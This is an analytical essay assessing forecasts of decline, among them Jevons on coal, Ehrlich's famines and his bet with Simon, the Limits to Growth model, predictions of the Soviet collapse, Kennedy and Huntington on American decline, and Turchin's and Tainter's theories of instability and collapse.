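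The post separates whether a change happened from whether it was bad, two questions that a phrase like "society will get worse" combines. Evidence can settle the first, but the second may depend on the judge's values, which the change itself may have altered. One commenter gave the example of devout early Americans, who would probably see today's secular United States as a catastrophe that no amount of wealth could make up for. Most of their descendants would disagree, even given the same facts. If people tend to adopt the values of the world they grow up in, neither the descendants' approval nor the ancestors' horror is more than weak evidence of whether the change was good.

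Unlike Marcuse, algon33 doesn't say that anyone is deceived. A critic of a new technology can also avoid the difficulty by choosing outcomes that both generations care about, such as whether children survive or people can find work. Other commenters noted that people don't get used to everything. Many dislike nuclear weapons or social media despite having grown up with them, and they can object without appealing to their grandparents' values.

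The most damaging reply in the comments was that the post had cherry-picked its examples. Other warnings failed: the Rapture did not come, and *Dungeons & Dragons* did not turn its players into Satanists. To find out how often such warnings come true, someone would have to collect them without knowing the results, for instance by taking every warning about new technology in one newspaper over a decade. Another commenter thought that legal gay marriage, one of the changes people had warned about, was a milestone in a shift in attitudes that had already begun, rather than its cause. The same commenter objected that the post's examples all concerned moral decline, so they are of little use in judging predictions that everyone will die. All three replies seem right, but they don't refute the point about values.

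### Stern on cultural despair in Germany

Cultural pessimism can also affect later events. In *The Politics of Cultural Despair* (1961), the historian Fritz Stern studied three German critics of modern life. Paul de Lagarde was a biblical scholar who wanted a new national religion. In *Rembrandt as Educator*, a bestseller of 1890, Julius Langbehn called for art and instinct to replace science. Arthur Moeller van den Bruck published *The Third Reich* in 1923. All three thought that commerce, parliaments and newspapers had made Germans shallow, and Lagarde and Langbehn blamed Jews for much of it. They hoped that a leader would restore the nation's unity.

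Stern found that the three critics helped teach educated Germans to despise liberal society and expect rescue from a national rebirth, so that many of their readers saw the Nazis as idealists. He didn't claim that the critics caused Nazism. Defeat in 1918, inflation and the Depression mattered too, and France and Britain had cultural pessimists but no Hitler came to power there. Despair can also lead to other kinds of politics, as it did for Horkheimer, Adorno and Marcuse, who were refugees from the Nazis. But the three critics had made liberal institutions harder to defend, and the regime that replaced those institutions was worse by the critics' own standards. Moeller met Hitler in 1922, thought little of him, and killed himself in 1925. The Nazis took up the title of his book. By July 1933 they had banned every other party, and in August they put a cheap radio on sale so that every household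 could hear Hitler's speeches.

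## Forecasts of famine and exhausted resources

Forecasts of famine or shortages are easier to check than Marcuse's because they involve things that can be measured, such as tons of coal, deaths from hunger or the price of tin. But critics have sometimes mistaken a calculation that something could not happen for a prediction that it would.

### Jevons and British coal

When William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, Britain mined more coal than any other country. He estimated that output was growing by 3.5 percent a year and projected future output at that rate. The table compares some of his projections with actual British output, in millions of tons.

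| Year | At 3.5 percent growth | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 84 | 84 |
| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
| 1931 | 929 | 219 |
| 1961 | 2,608 | 190 |

Jevons didn't expect Britain to reach the later figures. At that rate of growth, Britain would use about 103 billion tons of coal in 110 years, and a geologist had estimated that only 83 billion lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. He concluded that growth had to slow noticeably within a century. He feared that deeper mines would make fuel expensive and that Britain would lose its lead in manufacturing, but he did not expect the coal to run out, and in his preface he called the mines "literally inexhaustible".

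Two Royal Commissions still read the table as a prophecy and dismissed Jevons when coal output fell short of its figures, as the editor of the 1906 edition complained. Jevons came closest to a forecast when he wrote that consumption would probably be three or four times higher within half a century. According to the research site Our World in Data, output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tonnes, about 3.4 times the 1861 figure.

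Jevons was wrong about what would follow. He called large coal imports a "commercial impossibility and absurdity", but since 2001 Britain has imported more coal than it mines. He also considered the discovery of new sources of power, including sunlight, but thought it "would simply destroy our peculiar industrial supremacy", in a passage quoted in *Jevons on coal*. Britain did lose its supremacy, and the United States was mining more coal by 1899. But Jevons had tied both Britain's rank and its prosperity to coal, and the British are now many times richer than in 1865 with hardly any coal industry. The UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026) puts output in 2025 at 120,000 tonnes and attributes the fall in supply to lower demand.

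### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist known for his work on butterflies when he published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. Its first sentence was "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." The book eventually sold millions of copies, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*.

Ehrlich gave varying dates for the famines. In a 1967 article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), he predicted "vast famines" between 1970 and 1985. In a passage of the book reprinted by American Vision, a Christian advocacy group, he wrote that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's", and that everyone should plan on the pessimists being right. The Pulitzer Center reports a later forecast that 65 million of the dead would be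 Americans. The book's scenarios of plague and nuclear war don't belong in the table because Ehrlich called them possibilities.

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve | 1970–1985 | Famines killed fewer than 9 million people between 1970 and 2022 |
| 65 million Americans starve | 1970s | No famine in the United States |
| The world death rate rises substantially | No date | It fell |
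| India cannot feed 200 million more people | 1980 | India had about 170 million more by 1980 and 200 million more two years later, without mass starvation |
| Even odds that England no longer exists | 2000 | England still exists |

The last prediction, which Ehrlich made outside the book, is the only one with a probability. It earns a Brier score of 0.25.

The famine figure comes from the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which counts famines that killed at least 100,000 people. It estimates that they killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, including around 30 million in China between 1959 and 1961. If "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, Ehrlich's number was still more than twenty times too high, even with 37 extra years of deaths included in the count. According to the encyclopedia entry *The Population Bomb*, the world death rate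 fell from 13 to 10 per thousand over the following decades, and calories per person rose by 24 percent.

Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* traces Ehrlich's views to a family visit to Delhi in the 1960s. He was right that the population would grow quickly, and it has more than doubled since 1968. But like Cattell's forecast about intelligence, his forecast of famine depended on an unstated premise, that farmers could not raise their yields fast enough. In the spring his book came out, Indian farmers using new wheat varieties brought in a harvest about a third larger than any before it.

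Famine deaths have fallen much more than the number of famines. The World Peace Foundation counts about four new great famines per decade since 1950, compared with about five before. Deaths have also risen again recently. Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past* quotes an estimate of more than a million between 2020 and 2023. Many recent famines, such as Sudan's, have come with war, a different cause from the one Ehrlich named.

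Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) reports that he died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Dan Gardner, who had interviewed him twice at length, found that he admitted no major error in his early popular work. (Some of his defenders say that the warnings helped prevent the famines.)

### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that shortages correct themselves because scarcity raises a material's price, which leads people to look for more of it, use less of it or find a substitute. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive, and let his opponent pick the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

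The two sides worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy in September 1980. In September 1990 they would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. If the total was more than $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was less, Ehrlich would.

All five metals became cheaper. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that the prices of tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent and copper by over 20 percent, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. The price changes don't add up to that amount because they are based on annual averages.

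Tin shows how hard it is to separate Simon's insight from his luck. High prices in the 1970s encouraged mining in the Brazilian Amazon, and manufacturers replaced tin packaging with aluminium and plastic, much as Simon would have expected. But a group of governments had also been propping up the price by holding tin off the market. They ran out of money in 1985, and the price fell by more than half within six months. Simon could not have predicted from his theory that this collapse would come before September 1990.

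Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, compare Simon's position to a short sale, in which an investor profits if a price falls. Simon could win at most $1,000, since prices cannot fall below zero, but he would have owed $2,000 if the metals' prices had tripled. They think he should have bet on as many materials as possible, because one cartel or strike can decide a bet on only five metals. They add that Ehrlich would still have lost a bet on a broader basket.

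### Ninety-nine more bets

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) re-ran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, each time putting equal amounts of money into the same five metals.

| | Ten-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of periods | 99 | 84 |
| Won by Ehrlich | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Ehrlich's average return | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The actual bet covered one of the 15 worst decades for Ehrlich. The best decade for him would have been the last one studied, 1998 to 2008, when commodity prices boomed. Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon won mostly by luck and that his win is no argument against environmental regulation.

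They are right that one decade proved little, but their own result is weaker than the number of bets, 99, suggests. The periods overlap (1900–1910 shares nine years with 1901–1911), so the data contain only about eleven separate decades. Eleven tosses of a fair coin produce seven or more heads 27 percent of the time. When Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade, Ehrlich and Simon each won about half the bets.

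Ehrlich's average return also overstates how much prices rose. A price that rises by half and then falls by a third is back where it started, but the average of the two changes is a gain of about 8 percent. Since 1900, the real prices of the five metals have swung widely without rising much, although the world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. That long record is better evidence for Simon's view than the bet was. He could not have known who would win in a particular decade, but the lack of a lasting rise contradicts Ehrlich's theory, which predicted that prices would keep climbing.

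### What metal prices leave out

The bet tested metal prices. A mining company pays for labour and fuel, but often not for the river it pollutes, so a metal can become cheaper while its production does more damage. Ehrlich made this point after he lost. In a column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, he called the price of metals a minor matter next to the planet's declining capacity to absorb what people do to it. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor.

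That is a fair description of what the bet left out, but Ehrlich had agreed to the terms and chosen the metals. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new set of bets, mostly on environmental trends such as rising temperatures and shrinking tropical forests. Simon refused. According to *Truth Serum*, a post on Bryan Caplan's blog, he said the bets weren't really about human welfare. He compared his own forecasts to predicting better performances at the next Olympics, and the proposed bets to betting on the state of the track. Three researchers later checked the measurable trends and found that most had moved as Ehrlich and Schneider predicted in the first decade. Ehrlich could therefore be right about environmental damage while Simon was right about living standards, at least for a time.

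In another bet, made in 1995, the writer Kirkpatrick Sale staked $1,000 that society would collapse by 2020. He predicted that the dollar would be worthless, the poor would have risen against the rich, and there would have been serious environmental disasters. The media scholar Dave Karpf writes that the judge both sides had agreed on gave Sale the point on the environment but decided the bet against him.

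### How World3 works

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, had already made a more careful case for limits. It presented World3, a computer model they had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and industrialists. World3 covers the whole world from 1900 to 2100 and tracks population, industrial capital, food production, pollution and a single stock of non-renewable resources. At each step it adds what flows into each stock, such as births or new factories, and subtracts what flows out.

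Some of the links are reinforcing loops, in which more people have more children and more factories produce more machines for building factories. Growth ends because the best resources go first. As the stock shrinks, industry has to put a larger share of its capital into extracting the rest, which leaves less for everything else. In simplified form, industrial capital grows each year at the rate

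g = s(1 − f)/3 − 1/14

where s is the share of industrial output reinvested in industry and f is the share of capital tied up in extracting resources. The 3 means that it takes three dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, and the 14 is the average life of a factory in years. The table uses the model's 1972 values for f and assumes that s stays at 30 percent.

| Resources left | Capital needed to extract them | Growth of industrial capital |
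|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | +2.4% a year |
| 60% | 5% | +2.4% |
| 50% | 10% | +1.9% |
| 40% | 20% | +0.9% |
| 30% | 50% | −2.1% |
| 20% | 70% | −4.1% |

Industry grows at full speed until two-fifths of the resources are gone, and soon afterwards it shrinks. Farms then get less fertiliser, and hospitals get less equipment. Population keeps growing for a while because so many people are young. It falls once deaths from hunger and poor health care exceed births. This pattern of growing past a limit and then falling is called overshoot and collapse.

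In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, people go on behaving as they did before 1970, and the depletion of resources brings down industry, food production and population. When Meadows and her colleagues doubled the resources in the model, industry grew larger and its pollution brought down food production and population instead. They recommended that the world stop increasing its population and capital. Joseph Tainter later objected that a country that slowed its growth alone would risk domination by rivals.

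Economists have complained since 1972 that World3 has no prices. In the model, nobody opens a new mine or switches to aluminium because tin has become expensive, unless the modellers assume it in advance. The run with doubled resources is a partial reply, since it shows that relieving one shortage may only expose another limit. But that result depends on how harmful pollution is, and the modellers had little data on this.

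### The year 2000

The main conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* was that if growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits "within the next one hundred years", or by about 2072, and population and industrial capacity would then probably decline suddenly. Critics often say instead that it predicted the world would run out of oil or metals by 2000.

The mistake comes from a table of how long known reserves would last. If reserves would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a yearly rate r, they will last

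t = ln(1 + rs)/r

years. Copper reserves were enough for 36 years at a constant rate of use. With use growing by 4.6 percent a year, the formula gives 21 years, and with five times the reserves it gives 48. For oil, the corresponding figures were 31, 20 and 50 years. A critic who adds 20 to 1972 gets a world without oil in 1992. But the table showed how fast exponential growth eats through a fixed amount, as Jevons's did, and the book gave the larger reserves because companies would obviously find more. World3 itself began with far more, about 250 years' supply at the 1970 rate of use.

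The real forecast has other weaknesses. It depends on present trends continuing, and the dates on its charts were deliberately left vague. According to the blog post *Limits to Growth was right about collapse*, industrial output in the standard run starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. Other readers of the same charts expect the fall in population closer to 2050.

### Comparing the model with the data

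Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared World3 with several decades of data and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in *Update to limits to growth* (2021) with newer data and four scenarios. This time the data came closest to two other runs, one with doubled resources and one with very rapid technological progress. Growth stops within a decade or so in both, but only the doubled-resources run ends in collapse.

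The scenarios are hard to tell apart because their curves stay close together until growth stops. They stay close because, in the table of capital growth, extraction takes 5 percent of capital as long as more than 60 percent of the resources remain, whether the original stock was large or small. The good fit over fifty years therefore shows that the modellers described growth well, but it is weak evidence about whether a collapse will follow.

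*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the 2005 version of the model to match the data better. Some of the biggest changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital and the delay before pollution does harm. The new run still ended in overshoot and collapse within about a decade, though most peaks were higher and came a few years later. This doesn't test the collapse either, because Nebel and colleagues could fit the model only to years of growth. The equations that turn growth into decline still rest on the modellers' assumptions.

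The first real test of the recalibrated run has begun. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a post on the Seneca Effect blog, notes that the run implied a significant slump in the world economy by 2025 at the latest. The post adds recent figures for motor vehicle production to the chart, and they do not follow the model's falling curve. Vehicles are only one industry, but world manufacturing as a whole was also still growing in 2025.

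A delay of a few years would not refute a forecast that runs to 2072, but it does count against the standard run and its 2024 revision. The standard run can also be checked against population, which the United Nations expects to keep growing until the 2080s, half a century after the peak usually read from the run.

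## Forecasts of great-power decline and political breakdown

Some forecasts of decline have come true. Between 1970 and 1980, three writers used quite different evidence to predict the breakdown of the Soviet Union, which broke up in December 1991. Forecasts of American decline have a much worse record. Peter Turchin was wrong about Saudi Arabia, but he correctly predicted in 2010 that the United States and western Europe would become less stable.

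### Three forecasts of the Soviet collapse

The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* abroad in 1970. According to Al Majalla, he thought the Soviet system was destroying itself and that communism and capitalism were growing apart, whereas the physicist Andrei Sakharov had hoped they would grow more alike. Time's *An Apocalyptic View of Russia's Future* describes Amalrik's scenario, in which China would attack the Soviet Union between 1975 and 1980, once it had enough nuclear weapons and after the United States had come to terms with Beijing. Moscow would have to move troops out of Europe, and its allies there would break away. Soldiers would fire on rioters in Russian cities until a lost battle or a disturbance in Moscow toppled the regime.

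Much of what Amalrik predicted happened without the war with China he expected. Eastern Europe broke away first, and Germany reunited. He also imagined some of the republics forming a loose federation like the British Commonwealth, and in December 1991 eleven of them joined a Commonwealth of Independent States. The Soviet army did fight a demoralising war in Afghanistan, but that war was too small to empty Eastern Europe of Soviet troops. The satellites broke away because Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to use the troops he had there.

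Amalrik's date was partly a literary joke. Evans writes in *Notes on Andrei Amalrik* that Amalrik chose 1984 to remind readers of George Orwell's novel. In 1984, four years after Amalrik died in a car crash, Soviet jailers were still mocking the prediction to their prisoners.

Emmanuel Todd, a 25-year-old French historian, used population statistics to forecast the Soviet Union's collapse. In *The Final Fall* (1976) he wrote that "in ten, twenty or thirty years" the world would be astonished to see it dissolve, as quoted in Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society*. He had noticed that suicide and infant mortality were rising. The official infant death rate rose from about 23 per thousand births in 1971 to 28 in 1974, after which the government stopped publishing it. Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach later reported that Soviet health had been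 worsening since the mid-1960s, according to The New York Review of Books. Some demographers have since attributed much of the rise in infant deaths to better record-keeping in Central Asia, so Todd's best-known indicator may have been partly a statistical artefact.

According to Elhefnawy (2024), in *Looking Back at Emmanuel Todd's Record of Prediction*, Todd also described how the break-up would happen: stagnation would force reform, reform would loosen control, and the satellites would leave before the non-Russian republics. Events followed that order. Elhefnawy adds that Todd missed one important cause, the decision by many Soviet officials that they would do better as capitalists. Todd's time window was wide, but the prediction was still bold, because if states last 298 years on average and their risk of ending is constant, a given state has only about a 10 percent chance of ending within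 30 years.

The American sociologist Randall Collins based his forecast of Russian decline on geopolitical principles. As the blogger Ian Welsh summarises them, states with more resources than their neighbours tend to expand, and so do states on the edge of a region, which have fewer borders to defend. They eventually lose both advantages as they expand, because they have to hold more territory against more enemies. In a 1980 essay, Collins argued that Russia had reached this point. According to *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994), he expected Moscow to lose the Baltic, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia, and had trouble getting the essay into an academic journal.

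Accounts differ on when Randall Collins expected the Soviet Union to decline. Lipset and Bence quote him as saying that extensive decline was very likely before the twenty-first century, while Tsirel (2017), in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, says he gave the Soviet Union another 30 to 50 years. By Tsirel's account, the collapse happened roughly two decades earlier than Collins predicted. Tsirel also thinks that economic failure mattered more than long borders. Sanderson (1995), another sociologist, accepted that Collins had predicted the collapse but suspected that he was lucky.

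### The same forecast, made too early

A great many forecasts of Soviet collapse failed, though nobody has a full count. The journalists Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz found that between November 1917 and November 1919 The New York Times reported 91 times that the Bolsheviks were about to fall or had fallen. *Forecasts Early Bolshevik Collapse* (Smith, 2021) reprints a 1923 interview in which the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin predicted that the regime would soon collapse and be followed by democracy. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the American Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told President Roosevelt that Germany would defeat the Soviet Union in one to three months.

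Someone who predicted every year from 1918 that the Soviet regime would fall within fifteen years would have been wrong 59 times in a row and then right every year from 1977. So a correct forecast from the late 1970s is not very impressive unless the author also got the cause or the sequence right.

| Forecaster | Made | Deadline | Expected course | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorokin | 1923 | Soon | Democracy follows | The regime lasted another 68 years |
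| Amalrik | 1970 | 1984 | War with China, riots, national revolts | Seven years late, and no such war |
| Todd | 1976 | 1986–2006 | Stagnation, reform, loss of satellites, then republics | Correct |
| Bernard Levin | 1977 | 14 July 1989 | Secret reformers rise within the party | Close |
| Daniel Patrick Moynihan | 1979–1980 | 1980s | Economic decline and ethnic tension | Satellites left in 1989, republics in 1991 |
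| Collins | 1980 | 2000, or 2010–2030 | Overextension, then loss of border regions | Earlier than he expected |

Levin, a columnist for the London *Times*, came closest to the date. He described officials who obeyed every order but had privately admitted the truth about their country, and he predicted that one day enough of them would sit in the Politburo to change the country without barricades or gunfire. But he chose 14 July 1989, the bicentenary of the storming of the Bastille, "for neatness' sake", and wrote that guessing the date was neither possible nor useful.

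Most specialists expected the Soviet system to survive. Lipset and Bence blame this partly on politics, since many scholars on the left wanted the system to be reformable and those on the right thought it too strong to fall. They also think scholars who spend their careers explaining how a system works stop asking how it might fail. They cite a 1969 collection on the Soviet future, in which four of the six contributors from outside universities took collapse seriously, compared with two of the eight academics. This fits Tetlock's later finding that expertise did little to improve accuracy, but with only fourteen contributors, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the outsiders about 16 percent of the time.

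Todd's later record shows why one success is not enough reason to trust a forecaster. In *After the Empire* (2002) he predicted that the dollar would lose its privileged position and the United States would then lose its hegemony. Elhefnawy concludes that this had not happened two decades later, though he credits Todd with seeing that Russia's decline had bottomed out. In 2024 Todd published a book on the defeat of the West.

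### Kennedy on American overstretch

Paul Kennedy, a British historian at Yale, argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that a great power has to divide its wealth among defence, consumption and investment. As it grows rich it takes on commitments abroad, and it still has to defend them after rivals have started growing faster. If it then spends more on its armed forces, it has less to invest, and its economy falls further behind. Kennedy called this imperial overstretch.

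According to Porter's *Was Paul Kennedy Right?* (2015), only 38 of the book's 698 pages dealt with the American future, and Kennedy wrote them at his publisher's request. Those pages were milder than their reputation. Kennedy thought that the American share of world wealth and power would shrink, but that the country would remain "a very significant power in a multipolar world". He advised its leaders to let that share shrink "slowly and smoothly", and he thought the Soviet Union had worse problems.

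He therefore forecast relative decline, but gave no date or probability. Law & Liberty's *America's Obvious Decline in Power* calls this decline obvious because the American lead of 1945 was bound to shrink. But by Nye's figures, the lead had already shrunk by 1970, so a further fall was not inevitable. The figures in the table are approximate.

| Measure | 1987 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world output at market exchange rates | 28% | 26% |
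| US share, adjusted for differences in prices | About a fifth | 15% |
| Chinese share at market exchange rates | Under 2% | 17% |
| US output per person, after inflation | 100 | More than 180 |

Kennedy was barely right on the first measure and clearly right on the second. The share in the first measure fluctuated widely, rising above 30 percent around 2001 and falling to about 21 percent in 2011. The last row shows no absolute decline, since Americans became much richer over the same years.

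Kennedy wrongly expected Japan to keep rising, and Porter adds that he failed to foresee the American boom of the 1990s or how quickly the Soviet Union would fall. In Bunk's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers Redux*, Kennedy admits that if the book had come out in 1991 it "may well have missed its moment". He points out that China is a stronger rival than either Japan or the Soviet Union was. American defence spending has fallen from about 6 percent of output in 1987 to about 3 percent. But the federal government now spends more on interest than on its armed forces, which is closer to Kennedy's account of Habsburg Spain and its debts.

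### Huntington's five waves

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, replied to Kennedy and others in *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?* (1988). He counted five waves of declinism since the 1950s.

| Wave | What Americans feared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1958 | Sputnik, Soviet growth and Soviet missiles | A long American boom; the Soviet lead in missiles did not exist |
| Late 1960s | Vietnam and the end of American predominance | The war was lost, but no other country took America's place |
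| 1973 | The oil embargo | Oil prices eventually collapsed in 1986 |
| Late 1970s | Soviet advances abroad and weakness at home | The Soviet Union broke up |
| 1987–1988 | Deficits, the stock market crash and Japan | Japan stagnated from the early 1990s |

Some of the bad news in each wave was true. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold. The economist Charles Kindleberger went further and declared the dollar "finished as international money", but it is still the world's main reserve currency. The missile gap and the Japanese takeover were claims about facts, and both turned out to be false. The American Interest's *The Canard of Decline* (2013) therefore goes too far in calling declinism a morality tale that no evidence can refute.

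Huntington wrote that declinists "play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting", because frightened voters support reforms. On this view, every failed forecast of decline may have been a warning that helped prevent the decline. This explanation fits the first wave best, since the US government spent heavily on science and education after Sputnik. It does not fit the forecasts about Japan, whose long stagnation began when its own property bubble burst. Nor can warnings have prevented the Soviet missile lead, because that lead did not exist.

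Aysha (2003), in *Huntington's Shift to the Declinist Camp*, argues that Huntington later joined the declinists he had criticised. D'Eramo notes in *American Decline* that new forecasts of American decline followed the 2008 financial crisis. In 2020 the historian Harold James compared the United States to the late Soviet Union, and he returned to Kennedy's argument in *Is America the next Soviet Union?* (2024).

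Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026) makes a better case that the latest wave is different. Huntington expected renewal because American politics was open and the economy competitive, and the essay argues that both are now in doubt. Manufacturing output more than doubled between 1975 and 2000 but fell slightly between 2000 and 2025, an absolute decline in one sector. The essay still allows that a deteriorating United States could remain the strongest of several powers.

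### Turchin's forecast for 2010–2020

In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists what they expected of the next ten years. Turchin answered in a short letter that both the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable. He pointed to stagnant wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, too many graduates with advanced degrees, and growing public debt. He added that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020. He thought governments could avert the worst, for example with more progressive taxes.

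Peter Turchin writes in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (2020) that he had been collecting American data since about 2006 and that the results scared him. He uses a theory that the sociologist Jack Goldstone first proposed, in which revolutions are like earthquakes. Nobody can predict the trigger, such as a police killing, but pressure builds up slowly enough to measure.

The Political Stress Indicator, Ψ, measures that pressure as a product of three terms, which Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, define as follows:

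Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP, or mass mobilization potential, stands for popular distress:

MMP = (1/w) × (urban share of population) × (share of population aged 20–29)

Here w is the relative wage, a worker's wage divided by output per person. Distress grows when wages rise more slowly than output per person, and it is more dangerous when many people are young and live in cities.

EMP, or elite mobilization potential, stands for competition among the elites:

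EMP = (1/ε) × e/s

The number of elites relative to the population is e, their average income relative to output per person is ε, and s is the number of government jobs per person. Competition grows when more elites share the available income and offices. Turchin assumes that elites divide whatever the workers don't receive, so that ε = (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. Substituting this gives

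EMP = e² / (s(1 − λw))

A 10 percent rise in the relative number of elites therefore raises the term by 21 percent.

State fiscal distress (SFD) is public debt as a share of output, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. This example uses invented numbers, sets λ to 0.5, and holds everything not listed constant.

| Term | Change | Effect on Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Popular distress | Relative wage falls from 1.0 to 0.8 | × 1.25 |
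| Elite competition | Same fall in wages; relative number of elites rises 30% | × 1.41 |
| State fiscal distress | Debt rises from 60% to 90% of output, distrust from 60% to 80% | × 2.00 |
| All three | | × 3.52 |

If wages fell but the number of elites stayed the same, Ψ would rise by only 4 percent, because the existing elites would have more to share. The danger comes later, when profits from low wages have allowed more people to become rich. In the model, e grows at a rate proportional to (w₀ − w)/w, where w₀ is the wage at which there is no net movement into the elite. Turchin calculated the number of elites from wages rather than counting them directly, so two of the three terms depend heavily on the same data.

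### The check in 2020

Turchin and the sociologist Andrey Korotayev tested the forecast with the Cross-National Time-Series archive, which counts political events in news reports. A demonstration is a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people against the government, and a riot is a violent clash involving more than 100. In the United States, both peaked in the late 1960s and then stayed low until 2010. After 2010, both became about ten times as frequent, with five demonstrations for every riot. There were similar rises in Britain, France, Italy and Spain.

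This forecast succeeded in one respect because it beat extrapolation, which most of Tetlock's experts failed to do. Anyone extrapolating from the previous decades would have predicted continued calm. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that violence was declining in the short run as well as the long run.

Turchin and Korotayev scored a forecast that one of them had made, using a measure they chose afterwards. The letter containing the forecast had not said which events would count as instability. They used riots and demonstrations because revolutions and purges are too rare in Western democracies to show a trend. But a large peaceful march may not indicate instability, since it can be a sign that people still expect politicians to listen.

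Turchin's forecast also gave a direction but no probability or size, so its success should change a reader's mind only moderately. Suppose unrest had a 90 percent chance of rising if his theory was right and a 50 percent chance if it was wrong. A reader who initially gave the theory a 30 percent chance of being right should raise that to about 44 percent after seeing unrest rise. A correct forecast of a tenfold increase would have been much stronger evidence.

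Counts of events also depend on what newspapers print. Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive with a second database that Turchin had compiled, and the two showed similar broad trends. But the comparison only goes up to 2010, so the evidence for the rise comes from the archive alone. Better reporting alone probably can't explain a tenfold rise, because news had been moving online for years while the counts stayed low.

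Unrest rose in many countries at once, which is a harder problem for the forecast. Only the United States and Britain had full models, and the British one dates from 2017, but unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. Either all five countries were under similar pressure, or something they shared, such as the financial crisis or social media, set off protests regardless of the pressure in each. Turchin and Korotayev say that the 2010 forecast came from the structural model alone, although the letter also cited the 50-year cycle.

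Their data stopped in 2018, and in a postscript they expected turbulence to continue for years, since past periods of instability had typically lasted 10 to 15 years. That forecast has held up so far. Polls suggest that at least 15 million Americans joined the protests after the death of George Floyd in 2020, a crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021, and millions marched against President Trump in 2025. France had widespread riots in 2023 and England in 2024. The death toll has been less alarming. About 25 Americans died in political unrest in the whole of 2020, whereas riots in Detroit killed 43 people in one week of July 1967. *Histories of Decline* treated the American political crisis as real in June 2026, but it did not test Turchin's model.

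A high Ψ doesn't predict what form a crisis will take. Daniel Hoyer, Turchin and colleagues later compared more than 150 past crises and found that their consequences ranged from civil war to hardly any violence. Turchin's record therefore supports a forecast of more unrest better than a forecast of collapse.

### Tainter's theory without a date

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, canals or laws, and each addition takes resources to maintain. They start with the solutions that need the fewest resources and work best, so later ones bring smaller returns.

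Suppose a society with C units of complexity gains a benefit of 20√C and bears a burden of 1 for each unit. Going from 25 units to 36 adds 20 to the benefit and 11 to the burden. Going from 144 to 169 adds the same benefit but 25 to the burden, so the society would have been better off stopping earlier. But it may be unable to stop if an enemy is attacking or a harvest has failed. It uses up its reserves and raises taxes, and some of its people decide they would be better off without it. A shock it would once have survived can then cause it to collapse.

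Rome is Tainter's main example. Its early conquests paid for themselves, and after seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC the Romans stopped taxing their own citizens. Later the empire had long frontiers to guard and few rich neighbours left to plunder. To pay their soldiers, emperors cut the silver content of the coins from nearly 100 percent under Augustus to less than 5 percent by about AD 270. Eventually some peasants abandoned their land because of the taxes, and some welcomed the barbarians.

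Tainter's theory of diminishing returns on complexity explains why a shock might destroy an old empire that had survived worse ones, but he gives no unit for complexity and no level of returns at which collapse follows. He also acknowledges that a new source of energy can postpone the problem. Diminishing returns are easy to find in healthy societies. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet chips kept improving. Turchin's indicator has doubtful components, but anyone can calculate it each year and see whether it is rising.

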